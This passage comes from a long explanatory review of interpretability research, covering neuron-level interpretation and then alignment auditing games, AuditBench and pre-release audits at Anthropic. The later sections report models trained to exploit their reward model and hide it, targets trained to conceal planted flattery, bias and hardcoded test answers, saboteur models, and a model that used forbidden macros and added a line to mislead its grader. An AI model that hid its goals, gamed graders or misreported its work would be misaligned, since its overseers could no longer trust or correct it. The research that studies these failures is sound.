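He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks put unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have done this the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger version had several for particular kinds. This is stronger evidence than the rereading of old examples because it tested a prediction of superposition, which failed. But it comes from image models, and the result depends on what counts as easily interpretable.

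Cammarata proposes that the neurons that still look polysemantic result from recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds related triggers one after another as it learns. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find triggers that seem unrelated. But with enough intermediate steps, a researcher could connect almost any two triggers, so the explanation is convincing only when someone has observed the steps in that order during training.

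### One main job for 90 per cent of poles

A neuron's positive and negative activations often have different triggers. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and counts it separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Audits of much larger models, including Kimi K3, gave similar results.

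The OpenAI labelling project of 2023, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent reflects better tools and newer models, but also a looser standard, because a neuron can have "one main job, often with related offshoots" without having a label that predicts its activations accurately.

Cammarata explains in a note how much the 90 per cent depends on such choices. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Including these weak activations may raise the number of jobs found for the neuron from one to three. One automated tool reported unrelated jobs for this neuron, but in many of those cases it was activating where the word "boat" was likely to come next. The tool missed this because it examined only the text before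 each activation.

Counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons in the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small. He included a figure because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he asks readers not to rely on it too much.

### A gated neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Three weeks after the essay, Goodfire published measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who include Cammarata, studied an open model with 35 billion parameters. Its neurons are gated, which means that each one computes two totals from the residual stream and multiplies them:

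activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the stream, and g and u are two separate lists of input weights. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive totals almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If the first total (the gate) is 3 and the second is 2, the activation is 2.86 × 2 = 5.7, and if the second is −2, the activation is −5.7. If the gate is −3 and the second total is 2 or −2, the activation is about 0.3 in size.

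The model is also a mixture of experts. Each layer divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few for each token. Another expert, called the shared expert, processes every token.

To measure how many neurons matter, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest activations in each layer on each token and set the rest to zero. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer, so this kept 7.8 per cent of them. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

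How small that rise is depends on the model's scaling curve. On the invented curve from the section on SAEs, where ten times the training compute lowers the loss from 2.2 to 2.0, a 2.9 per cent rise from 2.0 would be like losing about half the compute. Inserting the reconstruction from OpenAI's SAE at one layer of GPT-4 was like losing 90 per cent of the compute, whereas Tigges and colleagues cut neurons in every layer at once. The two models differ, but the comparison favours the neurons.

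The 7.8 per cent figure excludes the shared expert, which the researchers left unchanged. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered that share to 12 per cent for the same loss.

inneratom-ai also found that the router can make neurons look cleaner than they are. Suppose that an expert receives only medical text. Its neurons will then seem to specialize in medical words, because the test never shows them anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens in place of the router, so much of the apparent cleanness came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

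### Sorting a neuron's uses into modes

Tigges and colleagues focus more on what a neuron does each time it activates than on whether the texts that activate it are similar. For a strong activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones use the neuron's output. They then group activations with similar connections and call each group a mode.

A neuron that responds to "Colorado", for instance, might usually receive input from neurons for American places and pass output to neurons for other facts about the state. In one example from the study, a Colorado neuron also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but say these have only a few modes, which their methods can identify.

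This is a reasonable way to define a job, but a neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still have one mode, so Goodfire's finding doesn't contradict the older observation that many neurons respond to unrelated things. The number of modes also depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to count as the same, just as Cammarata's 90 per cent depends on what counts as one job.

*NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns and that a single label for them is bound to be vague. It uses several AI agents with different roles to propose explanations, split a neuron's activations by meaning, and revise the descriptions against the real activations. Researchers who disagree about superposition can therefore produce similar results, a short list of descriptions for each neuron.

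### Agents write the labels, and a judge tests them

Goodfire used AI research agents, which can run their own experiments on a neuron, to write the descriptions. A judge model then used each description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text makes this test easy, for the same reason that the overly broad label "the word stop" passed EleutherAI's tests. If a neuron fires only on "Colorado" but its label is "US states", the judge makes a mistake only when a random passage mentions another state. Passages about other states would be a fairer test. The 95 per cent figure is good evidence that the labels describe something the neurons respond to, but weak evidence that they are precise.

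In a second test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. This recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be restored:

score = damage repaired by the simulation / most damage that could be repaired

If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and the simulation restores 0.06 of a possible 0.08, the score is 75 per cent (0.06/0.08), although 40 per cent of the damage remains. The test is also easier because it covers passages where the neuron fires strongly. If the real activation is 6, a poor guess of 3 is still much better than the zero of a switched-off neuron. Even so, the test measures whether a description is good enough to replace the neuron inside the model, which a detection score can't measure.

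Testing only strong activations matters less if they account for most of a neuron's effect. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Oikarinen and Weng had earlier found that a neuron's highest activations account for very little of its effect. These results could both be true despite the apparent conflict, because the top 3 per cent of a billion tokens is 30 million tokens, while a typical labelling prompt includes only a handful of passages. Together they suggest that an explainer should sample widely from the top few per cent.

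The descriptions were also detailed enough for a model to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Writing such text is harder than recognizing a suitable passage, but it doesn't show whether the neurons stay inactive on other text that fits their descriptions.

Goodfire's headline results don't include a cost per neuron. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, which also tests and revises its labels, cost $0.0061 per feature with GPT-4o mini, and they projected $0.124 with GPT-5.4. At those prices, labelling both signs of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would cost between about $5,600 and $114,000. Goodfire's agents may cost more because tracing a neuron's connections takes more computing.

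### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap, in the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined what neurons add to the output. Translating a neuron's output vector into words would show what the neuron contributes. The unembedding does this for neurons in the last layer, but later layers change the vectors that neurons in earlier layers write.

Shone and Dunlap therefore used the J-lens, or Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement in simple terms. A program nudges the residual stream at one layer and records how the stream changes at the final layer. Averaged over many tokens and prompts, the changes form a matrix, J, that describes the layer's typical influence on the output. The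 unembedding, U, turns the result into token scores:

token scores = U · J · w

Here w is the neuron's output vector. Suppose a stream has two entries, whose final values are the scores for "John" and "Mark" respectively. On average, raising the first entry by 1 at a middle layer changes the final stream by (0.5, 1), and raising the second by 1 changes it by (0, 2). A neuron with the output vector (2, −1) then changes the final stream by 2 × (0.5, 1) − 1 × (0, 2) = (1, 0) for each unit of activation, so it promotes "John" and has no effect on "Mark". Applying the unembedding directly would wrongly suggest that the neuron also suppresses "Mark".

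Because J is an average, it can be wrong about a particular text. Some tokens also produce very noisy measurements. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduce this problem by sorting activations into clusters and measuring a separate matrix for each. They then combine the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings.

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to re-examine three common objections to working with neurons. The first is that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs. They found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron from the first section shows how both can be true, since it fires on two unrelated subjects but makes the same contribution each time. Its activations are negative in these cases, so the lens has to be applied to −w to reveal "John".

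Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This is evidence against another objection, that neurons in separate layers can't be compared because layers represent concepts differently.

The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap did usually have to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still use them to understand how the model recalled it.

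The J-lens can only express a neuron's effect as a list of tokens, so a neuron that helps an attention head find the right word, or keeps track of grammar, may be important but have no readable output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also used neurons to audit models, which the next section covers.

AI agents have made this kind of study possible for people with little time or training. Elie, who is not an expert in interpretability, had Claude Fable suggest experiments on the J-lens and run them almost autonomously on a computing cluster. Elie writes that the work would never have happened otherwise, but warns that the experimental design might not make sense to an expert.

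### Circuits made of neurons

Anthropic's graphs scored worse when researchers built them from neurons (see the section on attribution graphs). In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce (2026) object that Anthropic selected the neurons by how strongly they fired, without measuring their effect on the answer. The Transluce team chose neurons by that effect instead.

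Their method, RelP, resembles attribution patching. Both multiply the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts by a gradient, but RelP takes the gradient from a simplified version of the model. As in an attribution graph, this version keeps the attention weights and normalization fixed at their values from the original run. RelP also fixes the non-linear part of SiLU and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two numbers.

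Without the halving, the credit would add up to twice a neuron's activation. Suppose its two factors are 3 and 2, so its activation is 6. The gradient for each factor is the other factor, so each would get a credit of 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12. With the halving, each factor gets 3 and the total is 6.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons destroyed the model's ability to choose the right form, which means that few neurons outside the circuit could replace them. The neuron circuits were as small as circuits made of SAE features. The method required one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

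They also explain why neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons. Those comparisons used the MLP layer's output, which is the sum of its neurons' contributions. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They then repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The program found 257 neurons with a strong effect on the answer "Austin". The researchers used the automated labels by Choi and colleagues to pick out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

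Changing one particular neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough on its own to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

Two different models and methods led to the same steps, which is good evidence that the steps are real. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their labels made sense, and the explanation leaves out the other 234, or 91 per cent of the circuit. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built a pipeline to automate more of the work.

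Neuron circuits more clearly save computing, because they don't require training a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 GPU-hours. Like an attribution graph, though, a neuron circuit doesn't explain why an attention head attends to a particular word, because the attention weights are held fixed.

### Superposition in the residual stream

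Superposition is only one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons, though people often treat the two as the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives other explanations. For example, two neurons could represent concept A as (0.7, 0.7) and concept B as (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron fires for both concepts, but there is no superposition, because the two directions are orthogonal and there are only as many concepts as neurons. Evidence that neurons are less polysemantic than expected therefore doesn't settle whether models use superposition, or where.

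Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, as in the earlier example where A and B together looked like a strong C, and correcting those errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. The stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 entries, or 112 neurons per entry, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular.

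Linsefors also cites a result from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. VPD produced fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition among neurons should produce more components than neurons. The argument applies to well-trained models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything in any layer.

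If Linsefors is right, a researcher can study MLP layers without a dictionary but still has trouble reading the residual stream between them. Suppose a neuron for France writes the vector (1, 0.2), and a neuron for cooking has input weights (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.2, so the France neuron appears to activate the cooking neuron, but the overlap may be an accident of packing many vectors into too few dimensions.

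In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study such accidental connections in a one-layer model. They use the term "interference weights" for those that are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. They write that a researcher could mistake these connections for real circuits even with a perfect set of concepts. Their paper came out two months before Cammarata's essay and describes neurons as polysemantic, the view the essay disputes.

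### Labelled neurons and an understood model

Several prominent researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford said that it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how leading models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

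Goodfire's measurements, which came out after these comments, partly rebut the charge that the essay is a hunch, but not Hilton's objection. Hilton's 0.01 per cent is a judgement, because there is no agreed way to measure what share of a model people understand, but it can be true even if Cammarata's 90 per cent is also true. Even if every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had a correct label, the labels alone wouldn't show which of the model's about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers work together, on which texts, or to what end. Predicting what a model will do requires knowing how its parts combine.

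Cammarata accepts some of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Growth in model size makes the combinations harder to study. The pattern that inneratom-ai measured in Gemma 3, where larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, also holds in three other families:

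| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Answering a narrow question may not require all these neurons, even in a large model. They preserve everything the model predicts about the next token, whereas the 200 neurons in the verb circuit only account for the choice between a singular and a plural verb. The larger numbers are more relevant to an auditor who wants to rule out unexpected behaviour, which is a much broader question. inneratom-ai is also preparing a labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate.

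The results also depend on the texts that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate how models behave in new situations, which existing texts may not cover. The Colorado neuron's tornado mode was rare but did appear. A mode that appears once in 100 billion tokens would probably not show up in a corpus of 10 billion, and the neuron's label would give no sign of it. It is also unknown whether the findings apply to leading commercial models, whose architectures are secret.

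Even the meaning of a single output vector may depend on its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that made a model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two vectors that each made the model perform one task but, when added together, made it perform a third, unrelated one. If neurons' output vectors had similar properties, the sum of several well-labelled neurons could have an effect that none of the labels describes. But Hewitt trained his vectors to have these properties, and neurons' output vectors may not have them. In the Dallas experiment, at least, changing whole groups of neurons mostly had the effects that their labels suggested.

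## Do the tools help an auditor find a hidden goal?

Before releasing a model, some developers run an alignment audit to check whether it has goals or habits they did not intend. If the auditors find nothing, they cannot tell whether the model is harmless or they missed something. So researchers also run auditing games, in which one team plants a goal in a model and another team tries to find it. These games can test whether interpretability tools work better than simpler methods, such as talking to the model.

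### A model trained to exploit its grader

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic devised the best-known auditing game in 2025. It uses a flaw in how developers train assistants. During training, a second model, called a reward model, scores the assistant's answers, and the assistant can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers.

The target, the model that auditors investigate, is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers trained it in two stages. They first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the target to act on 47 of these preferences and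 hide that it was doing so.

An auditor who asks for a few recipes may notice the chocolate in them, but to win the game the auditor has to find the goal behind all of the target's habits, which is to exploit what the target has learned are errors in reward models. Three of the four human teams that played found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Human auditors are poorly suited to comparing tools, because once they learn a model's hidden goal, they can't search for it again with a different tool. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts for meaningful statistics.

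### Agents take over the auditor's part

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three AI agents that do parts of an audit on their own. One, the investigator, chats with the target model, analyses its training data and uses interpretability tools. It won the auditing game in 13 per cent of runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the win rate rose to 42 per cent. Four independent runs with a 13 per cent chance each would include at least one win 43 per cent of the time, so the gain may come largely from making more attempts.

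Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which looks up training documents by meaning, were key to winning the auditing game. But the researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it may win less often on an unfamiliar target.

A second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88 per cent of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

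### Natural language autoencoders in the same game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which put activations into words. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the game. Its tools included a chat with the target, a search of the target's training data, SAE features and NLA explanations. They varied the combination of tools to measure what each one added.

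Each run ended with a report on the target's habits and their root cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the report. To succeed, a report had to establish that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. It could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding the relevant training data, or showing that the target's internals represented its habits as reward-model biases. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until the grader's results matched theirs. They also added a clause giving credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the 2025 grader had undervalued. The clause probably helped the agents with NLAs, but agents with SAEs could have benefited too.

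Anthropic's summary reports that the agent, with NLAs but no access to the training data, found the hidden goal 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without NLAs, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the answer and ran the NLA over that answer. Some of the explanations described the habit of adding chocolate as an instance of known reward-model biases. These descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

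NLAs mainly helped the agent connect a habit it had already noticed to the motive behind it. They did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

The improvement over other tools is large, but about six out of seven runs still failed. In the game, a grader who knows the answer picks out the correct reports, but the auditor of a real model would have to work out which of seven conflicting reports was right.

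The choice of layer also favoured the NLA. The researchers took activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. They also trained NLAs at a layer two thirds of the way through, the depth they used for their other Claude models. Those NLAs mentioned some of the target's individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs.

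The other is that the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, which had trained on the invented documents, although the NLA's own training data contained none of them. Its mentions of the Oxford study may therefore have come partly from its own weights, triggered by an activation about recipes or scoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training drew out knowledge the target already had. A correct lead is useful to an auditor wherever it comes from, and a developer can start an NLA from the model it is auditing in the same way. But the wins are weaker evidence that the motive was present in each activation.

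### Plain search of the training data

Agents that could search only the pretraining corpus, which included the invented documents, did well without examining the target's internals. They often searched for terms like "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. Giving these agents an NLA did not help, and the researchers describe it as almost a distraction.

Agents with access to all the training data did worse than those with only the pretraining corpus. The agents with full access seemed to assume a bad motive came from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there and missed the documents. In this setting, NLAs did raise the win rate.

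A developer who suspects a hidden goal should therefore search the training data early and choose carefully where to look. This may be harder in practice than in the game, where somebody wrote documents that state the idea behind the goal outright. Anthropic points out that the data behind a real problem might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible. Outside auditors often have no access to the training data.

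### Why the sparse autoencoder missed the motive

SAEs did not reliably raise the win rate with any combination of tools. In their reports, the agents cited SAE features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias.

The researchers trained the SAE on generic text, which rarely describes an assistant exploiting its reward model, and SAEs usually lack features for concepts that rare. When the target model adds chocolate to an omelette, the SAE has features for chocolate and recipes but not for the reason they appear together. An NLA can describe a rare idea by combining ordinary words.

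The 2025 agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on a corpus without the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE trained on documents that reveal the goal is mainly a complicated way to search for them. Even training the SAE on the target's data might not be enough if the model has inferred its goal from hints scattered across many documents, none of which states it.

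### AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviours

With only one target model, researchers cannot tell whether a tool works in general or only on that model. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with four versions for each of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations on AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

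The versions differ in how the researchers planted the behaviour and how they trained the model to hide it. They trained half the versions on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents that describe it. An automated attacker then tried to make each version reveal the behaviour, and another model rewrote the answers that did so to remove the revealing parts. The researchers trained some versions only to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained others with a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original answers.

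Sheshadri and colleagues found that document-trained models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts before this second stage, KTO, and on about 2 per cent after it. For conversation-trained models, the rate fell from about 9 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. This is easier than the reward-model game, which requires identifying the underlying motive, so the percentages are not comparable. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

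| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

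The three best tools are text completion, user sampling and prefilling, none of which reads activations. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of a reply. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's answer. These tools helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them.

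Five tools used the target's internals: two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer. They helped most on document-trained models that had learned to imitate the rewritten answers, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On KTO-trained targets, agents with these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat.

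The hardest targets were trained both on demonstrations and with KTO. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. These models conceal their behaviour best, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to catch a model that hides its goal competently. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of target most resembles future models, and warn that testing a tool on only one kind can create false confidence in it.

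Tools that don't use a model's internals may not score as highly on other problems either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which testing models without looking at their internals was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests. Researchers also trained a behaviour directly into each of the study's own target models, and this may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually.

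### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

One of the planted behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. On one of the easier targets, an agent limited to chat found it in one of 16 runs. An agent with an SAE received a list of active features about AI governance and regulation, asked the target about AI policy, and found the behaviour in eight runs. Agents with activation oracles found it in 14, and agents with two of the three best tools in the table found it in 15.

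Another target praised the work of Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No tool that used the target's internals helped to find this favouritism. The target had trained on conversations with users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, so with user sampling it wrote messages from such users. The agent then compared how the target treated staff from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

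Several tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One target model wrote code that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

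Some tools also misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. The researchers had to filter any SAE or oracle output in several stages before giving it to the agent, because the raw output was too long and noisy.

AuditBench measures a tool together with the agent that uses it. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence, so the rankings may change as agents improve. Researchers are also trying to get the target model to describe itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning.

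### Neurons as detectors, steering vectors and audit aids

Shone and Dunlap argued in their first paper that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In their second, they tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose suitable neurons, using the passages that activate them most, their automated labels and the tokens they promote.

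These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when nobody has collected such examples, for instance just after a new kind of misuse appears. Steering with the neurons' output vectors changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, so extra training seems to bring little benefit for steering.

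For audits, the researchers compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They did this on models with three kinds of planted fault:

- backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output

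Comparing the original model with its fine-tuned version helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining, which would explain why a neuron's label from the original model can still be informative after fine-tuning. But the method requires the weights of both versions, and it would not reveal a goal that the original model already had.

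Shone and Dunlap applied the same approach to unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the facts rather than remove them, and those that generalized best seemed to work through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. An ordinary test would not detect this because the model answers the questions wrongly whether the facts are hidden or removed.

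### Practical tasks or full reverse engineering

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that the team now works on problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence turns out well. The team chooses problems where it has a comparative advantage and measures progress with empirical feedback. It had already made SAE research a lower priority after simple probes did better than SAEs on practical tasks.

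The auditing results support judging interpretability tools by testing them on tasks with known answers and comparing them with simpler methods. Researchers learned only through such testing that an SAE can have a good reconstruction score and thousands of readable features and still not help an agent find a hidden goal.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim to fully understand how models work but now favours research that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have misbehaved in real settings, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Another is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey's evidence for this includes OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning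 of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cammarata gives the best reply, although his essay does not name DeepMind. He distinguishes studying a network's own neurons and circuits from starting with a list of supposed features and training a second model to extract them. If he is right that researchers gave up on the first approach too early, the disappointing results with SAEs count against the second approach, not against reverse engineering as a whole. Tigges and colleagues add that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it.

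Defenders of reverse engineering can also argue that practical tests cover only problems someone has thought of. Researchers chose the behaviour planted in each AuditBench target. A tool that found all 14 behaviours might still miss an unfamiliar kind of goal, and ruling out such goals would require a much more complete understanding of the model.

This is a good reason to continue the ambitious research, but it should still face practical tests. Nobody is yet close to fully explaining a large model, and people who work on neurons can test their methods in the same auditing games as everyone else, as Shone and Dunlap have begun to do. If neurons are the right units, agents that use them should eventually win more often than agents that only chat with the model.

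### Internal tools in audits before release

Anthropic has tested its pre-release procedure in a blind trial. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the trial was much easier than the reward-model game.

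In real audits, Anthropic's agents and interpretability tools have had different roles. The agent that holds hundreds of conversations found several behaviours through those conversations rather than by examining the model's activations. The Claude 4 system card, the report published with the model, describes these behaviours, including a "spiritual bliss" state into which the model tended to drift.

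Before releasing Opus 4.6, the auditors used steering to check whether the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. They weakened its internal representation of being tested by up to a tenth of the typical activation size and repeated nine alignment evaluations. The model showed almost no suspicion on six of them, even without steering. On the other three, stronger steering reduced both the suspicion the model expressed and the suspicion the NLA detected.

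The auditors also used NLAs to investigate a fault they called answer thrashing. Opus 4.6 would compute 24 as the answer to a problem and then repeatedly write 48, with apparent frustration. The auditors already suspected that the model had memorized training problems with wrong answers.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a case in which the written text gave no hint of the model's reasoning. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros (small automated scripts). It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it had not. The NLA explanations referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. Without these explanations, a reviewer could have taken the line for a careless mistake.

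Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report that any of these findings decided whether Anthropic released a model. In several cases the tools helped explain behaviour that people had already noticed by other means. The replies in Russian were obvious, and automated behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. The exception is a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, and the team plans to include NLA checks for this in future audits.

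## What it costs to apply these tools to a new model

A newly released model comes without dictionaries, feature labels or a natural language autoencoder (NLA), so anyone who wants to study it has to make these tools or wait for someone else to. The work consists of recording the model's activations, training a second model on them, labelling the features, and then answering each research question. The first three steps are set-up, while the last recurs and takes most of the researchers' time.

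Attribution patching needs neither a second model nor labels. Analyzing neurons requires labels but no second model. An NLA writes its own text, so it needs no labels, but each question takes more compute.

### From tokens to dollars

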